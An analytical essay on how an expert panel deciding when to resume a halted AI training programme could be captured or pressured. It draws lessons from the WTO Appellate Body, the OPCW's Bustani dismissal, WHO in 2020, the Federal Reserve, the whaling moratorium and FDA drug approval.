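In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because governments can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, while hardly anyone else will spend time opposing it to save a dollar. An AI catastrophe would harm people far more than losing a dollar, but a small and disputed chance of one may not hold their attention much better.

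Stigler thought researchers should work out what a regulation was really for by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture too easy to find, since almost any rule benefits somebody. They argue that an accuser should do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong.
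2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Suppose a panel raises the limit to 10^25 operations and the leading developer's shares jump 10%. This would look suspicious under Stigler's approach, but Carpenter and Moss would want much more evidence. Critics might have to show that the treaty allowed a 2% risk, that the panel dropped a cautious assumption without new evidence to get its risk estimate below 2%, and that the developer had offered jobs to the members who proposed the change. A written relaxation condition would help by defining what the public interest requires. But nobody can observe the true risk, so an accusation of capture would still be hard to prove or refute.

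Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or replaced the regulator. Under weak capture, the regulator still does more good than harm, so industry influence is not by itself a reason to give up on regulation. In a training halt, though, a single concession to industry on the decision to restart could do most of the possible damage.

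### Appointments: the World Trade Organization's empty court

The simplest way to control a body is to choose its members or keep its seats empty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Its rulings were binding unless every member government agreed to reject them, but any one government could block an appointment to the body.

The United States complained for years, under presidents of both parties, that judges on the World Trade Organization's appeals court were exceeding their mandate, especially in cases about American duties on cheap imports. In 2016 it blocked a second term for a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, because of his rulings. From 2017 it blocked every appointment. Each appeal needed three judges, and the terms of two of the last three ended on December 10, 2019. The final judge left in November 2020. A government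 that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the court has no members to hear the appeal. The European Union, China and others agreed in 2020 to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States didn't join them.

Leaving seats empty can stop a panel from acting, which helps whoever prefers the default outcome. If a resumption panel had to approve any restart, a government that wanted the halt to continue could refuse to fill vacancies. If the halt expired unless the panel renewed it, the same tactic would help a government that wanted to resume. The draft AI treaty has this weakness because the United States and China must agree on the technical body's head, so either could block an appointment.

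### Budget: the removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In May 2000 its member states unanimously reappointed him until May 2005. Less than two years after that vote, the United States asked him to resign.

Washington accused Bustani of financial mismanagement and of exceeding his role, for instance by offering his inspectors for work in Iraq. The organization was in trouble and expected to carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year, which Bustani blamed on chronic underfunding. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reported that the United States paid 22% of the budget and, according to an official of the organization, had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if he stayed. Bustani said he had been too independent. He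 later argued that Washington feared his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty because Iraq's membership would have complicated the case for war.

The way the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons counted abstentions decided whether its director-general, José Bustani, kept his job. In March 2002 an American no-confidence motion won 17 votes to 5 in the executive council, with 18 abstentions, but failed because it needed two-thirds of all council members. On April 22 a special conference of the member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The conference required only two-thirds of those voting yes or no, so fewer than half of the 98 states present were enough to remove him.

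Bustani took the organization to the Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international bodies. In July 2003, the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set aside his dismissal. The judges said that fixed terms protect the independence of officials like him, and that letting member states dismiss them at will would leave them vulnerable to "pressures and to political change". They awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 for the injury. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had held it for a year. If a government removed a member of the expert body to speed up a restart, that member might win a similar case, but long after developers had trained their models.

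### Information: one week in January 2020

A body that depends on a government for information can go wrong even if the government never interferes with its members or budget. WHO's Emergency Committee first met about the new coronavirus on January 22 and 23, 2020, when countries had confirmed fewer than 600 cases. Its members were divided, and the Director-General, Tedros, did not declare an emergency. He traveled to Beijing and met Xi Jinping on January 28. The committee met again on January 30, when there were about 7,800 cases. It recommended declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so that day.

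Critics accused WHO of delaying the declaration to please China. Its defenders replied that it had little evidence of spread outside China at the first meeting, and that it needed China's cooperation to learn more. The Associated Press later obtained recordings from early January in which WHO officials complained that China was giving them too little information. WHO was praising China's openness in public. An independent panel that reported in May 2021 concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by January 22. It also criticized the many governments that did little in the month after the declaration.

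Nobody has proved that Chinese pressure changed the committee's advice, but WHO's legitimacy suffered anyway. President Trump suspended American funding in April 2020, saying that WHO had been too trusting of China, and gave notice in July that the United States would leave. The Biden administration reversed this, but Trump cited the handling of the pandemic again when he withdrew in 2025. A resumption panel would depend on developers for access much as WHO depended on China, and might also hesitate to criticize them in public for fear of losing it.

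### Careers and shared outlook

In January 2011 Meredith Baker, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, voted to approve the cable company Comcast's takeover of NBCUniversal. Four months later she announced she was leaving to work for Comcast. Carpenter and Moss use her move to show the difference between a plausible case of capture and a proven one. She may have voted the same way without any thought of a job, but the public can't tell, and that doubt is harmful in itself.

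Regulators can also come to think like the industry without wanting anything from it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to have the new railroad commission abolished. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the "business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, although it shows only that Olney expected capture to happen.

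Carpenter and Moss count a shared outlook as capture only if companies deliberately created it to benefit themselves at the public's expense. By that definition, neither a panel of former AI engineers who sincerely thought developers could fix any problem nor a panel of safety researchers who thought no developer could would be captured. Either panel might still decide badly, which is another reason to include members with opposing views.

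### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve is much better protected than any international body, but President Trump's administration has severely tested that protection since 2025. In January 2026 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, over the renovation of its headquarters. Powell said he was threatened with charges because the Fed had set interest rates without following the president's preferences, according to the ABA Journal. A judge blocked the department's subpoenas, saying that prosecutors had produced "essentially zero evidence" of a crime, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Justice Department drops criminal probe of Fed chair Powell*. Axios' *DOJ drops criminal probe into Fed chair Jerome Powell* (2026) reported that a Republican senator, Thom Tillis, had refused to let the nomination of Powell's successor,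 Kevin Warsh, go forward until the investigation closed. The department dropped it in April, and Warsh has since become chair.

Trump had also tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in August 2025. No president had ever fired a governor. By law, governors serve 14-year terms and a president can remove them only "for cause". Trump cited an allegation that Cook had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. She argued that his real reason for trying to fire her was that he wanted lower interest rates.

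On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about protections against dismissal, with opposite results. In Trump v. Slaughter, it ruled 6–3 that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will too.

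But in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority held that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It also upheld governors' protection from dismissal, citing a tradition of independent national banks dating to the country's founding. The majority reasoned that if any alleged misstep could justify dismissal, governors would have that threat in mind when they voted.

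The court didn't decide whether the allegation against Cook was sufficient cause to remove her, and the attempt to do so continues. In October Trump set up a committee that includes his top economic adviser to investigate her, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made. The hearing date is December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

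These rulings would affect any American agency that carried out a resumption panel's decisions. The Fed is so far the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies might need a precedent from the founding era to qualify, which an AI regulator lacks. Congress could instead require a quorum for the agency to raise the limit. If a president fired the members who refused to raise it, too few would remain to vote, and the limit would stay until the Senate confirmed replacements. But a president who wanted a longer halt could also get one by firing members.

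### How common the pressure is

In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, the economist Carola Binder searched analysts' reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to early 2019 and found at least one report of political pressure for 39% of the banks. In over 90% of cases, politicians wanted easier money, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. The version of the study published in 2021 reports that about 10% of the banks faced pressure in an average year. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) uses the same data to show that pressure was about twice as common under populist leaders.

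Legal independence did not seem to protect central banks from political pressure. Across the whole sample the two were unrelated, although in poorer countries, banks with stronger legal protection faced slightly less pressure. Pressure was associated with higher inflation, and legal independence was not associated with lower inflation. The data can't include pressure that analysts never heard about, and politicians may have no reason to complain about a bank that always obeys. Even so, a treaty that merely declared its expert panel independent would probably not stop governments from pressuring it.

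### Who would lean on a resumption panel

| Who | What they might gain | How they could act on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Developers ready to train a stronger model | An early restart would bring revenue and a lead over rivals | Offer members jobs, show them selected evidence, or threaten lawsuits |
| The government of the leading country | An early restart could bring a military and economic advantage | Withhold funding, or investigate members it disliked |
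| The government of a country that is behind | Delay would give it time to catch up | Block appointments, or dispute every test result |
| Companies that profit from existing models | Delay would hold back better competing products | Lobby for tests that newcomers can't afford |
| Campaigners for a permanent ban | Delay would prevent training they consider too dangerous | Fill the panel with sympathizers, or keep raising the standard of proof |

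Campaigners usually have less money than companies, but Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can also capture a regulator if they value something such as safety more than the public does. Campaigners could also recruit allied states, a tactic used in the whaling commission. Arguing openly for a strict standard is ordinary politics, but getting the panel to replace the treaty's standard with a stricter one that governments had never accepted would be capture.

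### Which safeguards hold up

Long, staggered terms slow down a takeover, though they also protect a member whom a developer has captured. The Fed has seven governors, and one 14-year term ends every two years, so a president normally fills only two seats in a four-year term unless others leave early. But a term protects a member only if someone can enforce it in time. Governments removed Bustani with three years left in his term, and he only received compensation afterward. When the president tried to remove Cook, whose term runs until 2038, the American courts kept her in office while she sued. A treaty should therefore keep an accused member in place until an independent tribunal has ruled. It should also let members whose terms have ended stay until their successors arrive, a rule that would have kept the Appellate Body running.

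Secure funding would have weakened the threat against Bustani. If one state pays 22% of a panel's budget, a reserve worth 66% of a year's spending could replace its share for three years. Governments would have to fund the reserve before the panel made any decision that angered them.

Publishing an expert body's reasoning makes it harder to change a verdict for reasons that nobody will defend in public. In January 2020, WHO said that its committee was divided but didn't publish the members' individual arguments, so outsiders had to guess whether the decision was based on evidence or diplomacy. However, publication can't reveal pressure applied in a private phone call, and members are easier to punish when their votes are public.

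Outside reviewers found fault with both Bustani's dismissal and WHO's delay, but they did so more than a year after each event. A decision to restart training would need a short review before it took effect.

A legal right to override the panel may reduce secret pressure on it. In 1961 the Canadian government introduced a bill to remove the head of its central bank, James Coyne, over a policy dispute. The Senate defeated it, and Coyne then resigned. A 1967 law now lets the finance minister give the bank a binding order on monetary policy, but only in writing and in public. No minister has used this power, probably because doing so would make the government plainly responsible for the result. A government desperate to win an AI race might accept that responsibility, so an override that ended a halt should also require the agreement of other states and a waiting period.

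### Does power attract attack?

Critics of binding authority say it gives everyone a reason to fight for control of the body that holds it. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) supports this to some extent, finding that governments have increasingly chosen central bank governors for political reasons since the 1980s, particularly after reforms meant to protect the banks from interference. Politicians who could no longer give the banks orders apparently took more care over whom they appointed. The WTO's Appellate Body also became a target because its rulings were binding.

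However, weak bodies come under attack too. Bustani's staff could inspect and report but not punish anyone, and WHO's Emergency Committee only gives advice. Suppose a government would gain 100 from getting its way on resumption. If an advisory panel's opinion settles the matter 30% of the time, and an attempt to control the panel works 40% of the time, the attempt is worth

100 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12.

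If a binding panel always settles the matter, but strong protections cut the chance of success to 10%, the attempt is worth

100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10.

The powerful panel is then a slightly less attractive target than the advisory panel. If it had only the advisory panel's weak protections, it would be worth 40 and would be by far the more attractive target. Governments shouldn't give a panel binding authority unless they also protect it much better than they protected Bustani.

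The Fed withstood the pressure on Powell and Cook partly because judges and a senator defended it, and a resumption panel would need defenders inside the great powers. Legal independence alone didn't save the Second Bank of the United States, whose private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors. President Andrew Jackson attacked it as a tool of the rich and vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. Voters reelected him that year, and the country didn't have another central bank until 1913.

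## The whaling moratorium and its unused scientific exit procedure

An expert body can keep its members, budget and reputation and still have no effect if governments decline to use its work. This happened to the scientists who advise the International Whaling Commission. In 1982 governments voted to stop commercial whaling until they knew more about whale stocks. Their scientists then spent eight years designing a safe way to resume whaling, which governments accepted but have never used.

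### A pause with a review date

The International Whaling Commission regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, which requires it to base its rules on scientific findings. Changing a catch limit requires three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, and a government that objects in time isn't bound by the change. In the early decades nearly every member hunted whales, and governments ignored their scientists in order to kill more of them. *Role and Problems of the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission* (Morishita and Goodman, 2005) reports that members rejected scientific advice to cut quotas in the 1950s, and that Antarctic stocks then collapsed.

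In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium. The Commission's Scientific Committee agreed by consensus that it couldn't justify a blanket ban, and the Commission, which then had 14 members, rejected the idea. By its 1982 annual meeting it had 37 members. Goodman (2017) writes in *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* that opponents of whaling had recruited new members to reach three-quarters of the votes. Goodman has served on Japan's delegation since 1998, but the growth in membership isn't in dispute.

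The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Japan, Norway, Iceland, the Soviet Union, Brazil, Peru and South Korea voted against it. It would have failed if two of the abstaining countries had voted no.

The new clause set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. It required the Commission to keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the Commission had to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision". Several supporters described the ban as temporary. In 1981 the British delegation had said it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", as Morishita (2013) notes in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*.

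However, the clause had no expiry date. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995) points out that the ban would therefore continue without another vote, and that ending it would take another three-quarters majority. A minority of just over a quarter could keep it in force, whatever the review found.

### How the exit procedure works

The Commission's earlier method for setting quotas required facts about each stock that scientists often didn't have, such as how fast it could reproduce. Its replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, needs only a record of past catches and estimates of the current population from surveys at sea. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) restates the Commission's specification.

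The procedure begins with a simple model of how a whale stock changes from one year to the next:

next year's stock = P − C + 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − (P/P₀)²),

where P is the number of whales now, C is the year's catch, P₀ is the number before whaling began and μ measures how productive the stock is. Growth slows as the stock approaches its original size.

The catch limit then depends on D, the current stock as a share of the original one (P/P₀). If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. Above that,

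limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P.

Suppose a stock once had 50,000 whales and now has 35,000, so that D is 0.70, and that μ is 0.02. The limit is

3 × 0.02 × (0.70 − 0.54) × 35,000 = 336 whales.

In the model, this stock would grow by about 506 whales that year without hunting, so it still grows despite the hunt. If it had 40,000 whales, the catch limit would be 624 but growth without hunting would be only about 409, so the stock would shrink. The catch limit equals growth when the stock is at about 75% of its original size. Hunting stops if the stock falls to 27,000 whales or fewer.

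Nobody knows μ or D exactly, so the procedure calculates the catch limit across the range of possible values and gives more weight to values that fit the surveys better. It then picks a cautious limit, with about 41% of the weight below it. It also gives the surveys less influence than standard statistics would.

This method puts the burden of proof on the whalers, who get a quota only when surveys provide enough evidence that the stock is healthy. Before any survey, the procedure treats every value of D between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so there is a 54% chance that the stock is below the cutoff. Because 54% is more than 41%, the limit is zero.

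The Scientific Committee tested five candidate procedures on simulated whale populations before choosing this one in 1991. Hammond and Donovan describe tests of how its core formula performed when catch records and surveys contained errors and when assumptions about how whale populations grow were wrong. Morishita adds that the procedure accounts for environmental disasters. He cites the fisheries scientist Doug Butterworth's judgment that rules this strict would force almost every fishery in the world to close.

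Governments chose how cautious the procedure should be. In 1991 the Commission set the 54% cutoff and decided that after 100 years of hunting a stock should be at 72% of its original size. The scientists then adjusted the formula to meet that target. Supporters of central bank independence recommend the same division of labor, except that here governments kept the right to ignore the result.

### Hammond's resignation

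In 1992, two years after the 1990 deadline, the Commission's secretary wrote in *Whither Whaling?* (Gambell, 1992) that the Antarctic's three-quarters of a million minke whales should be able to sustain modest catches. The Commission accepted a draft of the procedure that year. In 1993 the Scientific Committee finished its part of the work and unanimously recommended that the Commission adopt the procedure.

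The Commission met in Kyoto that May. Several delegations praised the procedure and agreed that it was complete, but the Commission didn't adopt it. Philip Hammond, a British scientist, resigned as the committee's chair. In his letter, which Morishita reprints, he wrote that the reasons for the Commission's decision "were nothing to do with science". He asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice "with such contempt".

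Hammond also said that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the moratorium, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. Governments would still have had to settle whether whalers could kill whales humanely and how observers would check the catch. So the calculation method they rejected in Kyoto would not by itself have let anyone kill a whale. Those who wanted a permanent ban may have feared that a limit of zero would be harder to defend once the committee could publish a safe quota.

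Norway had objected to the moratorium in 1982, so it wasn't bound, and it resumed commercial whaling a month after the meeting. Japan had objected too, but withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Japan kept whaling under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program didn't qualify for the exemption.

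### Twelve years of talks about inspectors

In 1994 the International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure after all. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* declared the main scientific work complete, but added that nobody should apply the procedure until governments had also agreed on an inspection scheme and written everything into the treaty's binding rules. Even then, the scientists would only calculate the catch limits, and the Commission would have to approve them.

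In the resolution, the Commission explained that it wanted inspectors because it had just learned that the Soviet Union had failed to report many of its catches, including large numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. Researchers later estimated that about 180,000 whales went unreported.

False records would also distort the catch limits, because past catches are one of the formula's two inputs. In the example above, suppose whalers had hidden so many catches that the original stock was estimated at 50,000 when it was really 70,000. The 35,000 survivors would be 50% of the original stock, and the correct limit would be zero instead of 336. The simulations had allowed for errors in the catch record, which reduced this danger but didn't remove it.

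The talks lasted until 2006. According to the International Whaling Commission's own history, negotiators disagreed about how many international observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 1998 the Commission also agreed to subtract all other known whale deaths caused by people, such as drowning in fishing nets, from any commercial catch limit. This made biological sense, but it also made the quotas smaller.

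In 2004 the Commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package that would end the moratorium on a set date and, for about the first five years, allow countries to whale only in their own waters. Some governments thought it was a good basis for agreement. Others objected to any link between the inspection scheme and the end of the moratorium, and considered the rules on animal welfare and enforcement too weak. A year later Japan proposed its own version, which lost by 23 votes to 29. In 2006 the working group reported that the talks were at an impasse.

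Each side blamed the other. Opponents of whaling said the whaling countries resisted international observers and refused to pay for enforcement. Morishita, who has represented Japan at the Commission, says that whenever the whaling side accepted one condition, its opponents produced another. The disagreement over whether inspection should lead to whaling at all suggests he is at least partly right, since governments that intended to keep the ban regardless had no reason to finish the rules for ending it.

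### Recruiting votes

Both sides could see that the outcome depended on which countries were members. The treaty lets any country join by notifying the US government, without existing members' approval. Critics have long accused Japan of using foreign aid to win the support of small Caribbean, Pacific and African states, though Japan denies buying votes. Goodman similarly accuses the anti-whaling side of recruiting members before 1982.

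By 2006 the two camps were almost equal, and recruitment had given each enough votes to block binding changes but not enough to pass them. At a meeting in St. Kitts and Nevis that year, the whaling side passed, by a single vote, a resolution declaring that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". A resolution needs only a simple majority but has no legal force, so the ban continued.

A compromise proposed in 2010 was meant to get around this. The Commission would have tolerated some whaling for ten years in return for much smaller catches, while the moratorium stayed on the books. Campaigners and the Australian press attacked the proposal as the end of the ban, and it failed. Morishita argues that opposing whaling does most governments no political harm at home, whereas compromising is risky. He has an interest in saying so, but it is otherwise hard to explain why governments that wanted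 fewer whales killed rejected a deal that he says would have substantially reduced the catch.

### Brazil, and Japan's departure

Japan made its last attempt in September 2018, at a meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil. It proposed catch limits for a few abundant whale stocks, a new committee on sustainable whaling, and a simple majority for future decisions on quotas. AWI's *2018* (2018), a daily account by an American animal welfare group that opposes whaling, records that the package lost 27 to 41, with 2 abstentions. The day before, the meeting had voted 40 to 27 for a nonbinding declaration favoring nonlethal uses of whales.

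Under a simple majority rule, Japan's package would still have failed, but a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic would have passed. The sanctuary proposal won 39 votes to 25 at the same meeting and failed because it needed 48. India, which opposed whaling, supported Japan's proposed change to the voting rule for this reason.

Japan announced in December 2018 that it was leaving the International Whaling Commission. Its withdrawal took effect on June 30, 2019. Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day but gave up its Antarctic hunt.

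Outside the Commission, Japan began to use the procedure that the Commission had shelved. Japan's RMP Team's *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales* set yearly limits of 174 sei whales, 187 Bryde's whales and 180 minke whales, a total of about 0.6% of the three stocks. But the team aimed to leave stocks at 60% of their original size, as Norway does, instead of the 72% that governments had agreed on. The whaling countries didn't invent the 60% target, since it was one of three levels for which scientists had adjusted the formula, according to Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006). Still, once no outside body had to approve the result, each country chose the level of caution that suited it.

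The Commission met again in Hobart, Australia, from September 28 to October 2, 2026 (IANS, *India reaffirms commitment to conservation of Whales at IWC-70*, 2026). Antigua and Barbuda, with Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis and others, proposed a resolution aimed at reviving commercial whaling, but it was withdrawn on the last day (Kessler, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary again fell short of the majority it needed (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, 2026). The moratorium remains in force, but three countries, Japan, Norway and Iceland, still hunt whales commercially.

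### A broken promise, or a different question

Whaling states regard this as a broken promise. They had accepted, or at least lived under, a pause whose stated purpose was to let scientists fill gaps in their knowledge. The scientists unanimously agreed that they had filled those gaps, but governments then gave other reasons to wait. The whaling states can also point to the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, which the Commission created in 1994 at the same meeting that accepted the procedure. The sanctuary prohibits commercial whaling around Antarctica "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales there, so no survey result would lift the ban.

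Their opponents reply that the 1982 clause required governments only to "consider" new limits, and that the procedure calculates how many whales people can safely catch. By the 1990s many governments were asking whether people should kill whales at all. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* opposes all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous peoples who depend on it. This objection is moral, so a population model is irrelevant to it. The concern was not entirely new, as Britain had said in 1979 that any resumption should depend on better killing methods as well as the recovery of stocks.

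The opponents are right that scientists had no authority to settle the moral question, and the Soviet deception alone justified demanding inspectors. Their case is weakest on candor. A government that opposes whaling on principle can say so and vote against it, but some governments, Hammond wrote, justified refusing to adopt the procedure "on 'scientific' grounds" by quoting his committee's report out of context. That damaged the scientists' work without settling the moral argument, and it gave the whaling states reason to think no evidence would ever be enough.

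### If the scientists had held binding authority

If the catch limits calculated by the Scientific Committee had taken effect automatically from 1993, the moratorium would probably have ended for a few abundant stocks, such as minke whales in the North Atlantic, and Japan would have had much less reason to leave. The governments that opposed whaling would have been angry instead. Leaving the treaty would have protected no whales, so they would more likely have stayed and tried to control the scientists.

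A simple majority of the Commission can change the committee's rules and agenda, so governments already had a way to control its work. Goodman notes that in 1997 the Commission told the committee not to consider minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere for the procedure unless governments asked it to. Binding authority over quotas would have made little difference, because the committee needed permission to examine the largest stock.

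The scientists might not have stayed united either. Morishita and Goodman, both on the Japanese side of the dispute, write that the committee took more than ten years to apply the procedure to minke whales in the North Pacific. Its members disagreed about how many separate stocks lived there and how plausible each theory was. Most eventually backed a version that allowed a catch of about 135 whales, nearly all of them too far offshore for Japan's coastal whalers. Morishita and Goodman call the delay a political strategy, although the boundaries between whale stocks are hard to establish. Whatever the reason for the delay, the committee agreed on a general formula much more easily than on a quota for particular whalers.

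Governments also probably would not have granted the committee such authority. The committee never recommended the blanket ban of 1982. If its advice had been binding then, it might have ended hunting of depleted stocks and left others open, and there would have been no moratorium to end. Governments that wanted a complete ban would probably not have voted for that arrangement.

A different default would have changed the outcome more simply, with the same countries, opinions and science. If a limit calculated by the scientists had stood unless three-quarters of voting governments rejected it, the 41 votes against Japan's package in 2018 would have fallen ten short, and whaling would have resumed. It would also have resumed if the moratorium had been set to expire unless three-quarters voted to renew it. A state asked to join an AI halt should therefore examine the voting rule for ending it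 at least as closely as the scientific condition.

### What would be different with AI

Biologists could test their catch-limit formula on simulated whale populations before anyone relied on it, but nobody has a comparable model of how dangerous abilities develop in AI systems. Governments that rejected a panel's recommendation to resume training would therefore have honest scientific reasons more often than in the whaling case.

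The countries voting on an AI halt might also have more to lose by prolonging it. Most members of the Whaling Commission have no whalers, so they lose nothing by voting for catch limits of zero. The United States and China would lose a great deal from an AI halt and would have strong reasons to end it if they thought it was safe to do so. If those two countries controlled the vote, the halt would be less likely to drift on for forty years. But if every country had an equal vote, most voters would have no frontier developers of their own, and they could keep the halt in place as non-whaling countries have kept the whaling moratorium.

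The reasons for a halt could change, as they did with whaling. Governments might stop training because they feared a catastrophe and later want to extend the halt to protect jobs. They would be entitled to do so, but the treaty could require them to do it openly, by first publishing the panel's finding and then voting separately on whether to extend the halt for other reasons. Each state would then know whether resuming training depended on better evidence or on governments changing their minds.

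The whaling moratorium and an AI halt differ most in what happens when a member leaves. Japan's departure added a few hundred whales a year to the catch in its own waters and ended its hunt in the Antarctic. Other governments protested, but none was in danger, and the moratorium survived. A great power that left an AI halt after years of waiting could train a system that endangered everyone, and its rivals would have to decide within weeks whether to follow it or try to stop it.

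## Whether expert regulators keep bans in place to avoid blame

Governments kept the whaling moratorium in force against their scientists' advice. With AI, some critics fear that the experts themselves would prolong a halt to avoid blame. If the panel let training resume and a disaster followed, investigators could trace the harm to a specific decision and the people who made it. If the panel waited too long, some people might die of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure, but nobody could identify them, and few would blame the panel.

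Drug regulators are often blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for blocking a good one. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), earned a medal from President Kennedy for blocking the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries. Seidman, in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, quotes Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, who said that Congress had held countless hearings criticizing approvals, but that he couldn't find one that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

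### How blame changes the limit

As in the earlier example, society gains from resuming training when the risk p is below B/C, the benefit divided by the loss from a catastrophe. Now suppose the regulator feels only a share b of the benefit and a share a of the loss. It will resume when b × B is greater than a × p × C, which means

p < (b/a) × (B/C).

If B/C is 1% and the regulator feels the benefit only a tenth as strongly as the loss, the highest risk it will accept falls from 1% to 0.1%. At a risk of 0.5%, it would keep the halt in place even though society would gain by ending it. If safety research halved the risk every year, the halt would last about three years and four months longer than it should.

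The blame-avoidance formula applies to accidents that people survive. If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to hold an inquiry, and panel members would have the same reason as anyone else to fear that outcome. A panel worried about its reputation would probably be most overcautious about smaller disasters.

### Evidence from drug approval

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, according to a table from a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, reproduced in Stanford University teaching material.

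To test whether the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs, Peltzman compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. If false claims had misled doctors, demand should have fallen as they learned the truth. It hardly changed, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He estimated that patients saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The Becker Friedman Institute compares the net cost to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

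FDA officials disputed this at Senate hearings in 1973. They said that the decline had begun before 1962, that the number of important new drugs had held steady, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. They also said that Americans lacked no valuable drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this last claim was almost circular, because the FDA considered a drug "known to be safe and effective" only if the evidence met its own standard for approval.

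The senators' best objection was that doctors often prescribe badly. If doctors never discover that a drug is useless, demand stays high and Peltzman's method doesn't detect the waste. Peltzman also had trouble naming drugs that Americans were missing. One he mentioned, the British heart drug practolol, turned out to cause serious eye damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

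William Wardell, a pharmacologist, made a more detailed case by comparing the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. The FDA took this criticism more seriously. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, which several staff members attributed to one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency's managers intervened, and by 1974 Wardell was telling Congress that the FDA had improved markedly. So the regulator could correct excessive caution after being shown the harm it did.

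Peltzman and Wardell measured delay, but delay can have causes other than fear of blame. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator that guards its reputation for safety and regards approval as hard to reverse. Waiting gives it time to learn more about a drug, so it may reasonably hold back even when the expected benefits already exceed the risks. Companies and organized patients also press it to decide sooner. Workload affects delay too. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith 2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. An agency that delayed only to avoid blame would have had little reason to use the extra staff to decide faster.

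*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimated how strict the regulator should be. It used data on death and disability to weigh the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm from rejecting a good one. By convention, a trial is designed so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly on average, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

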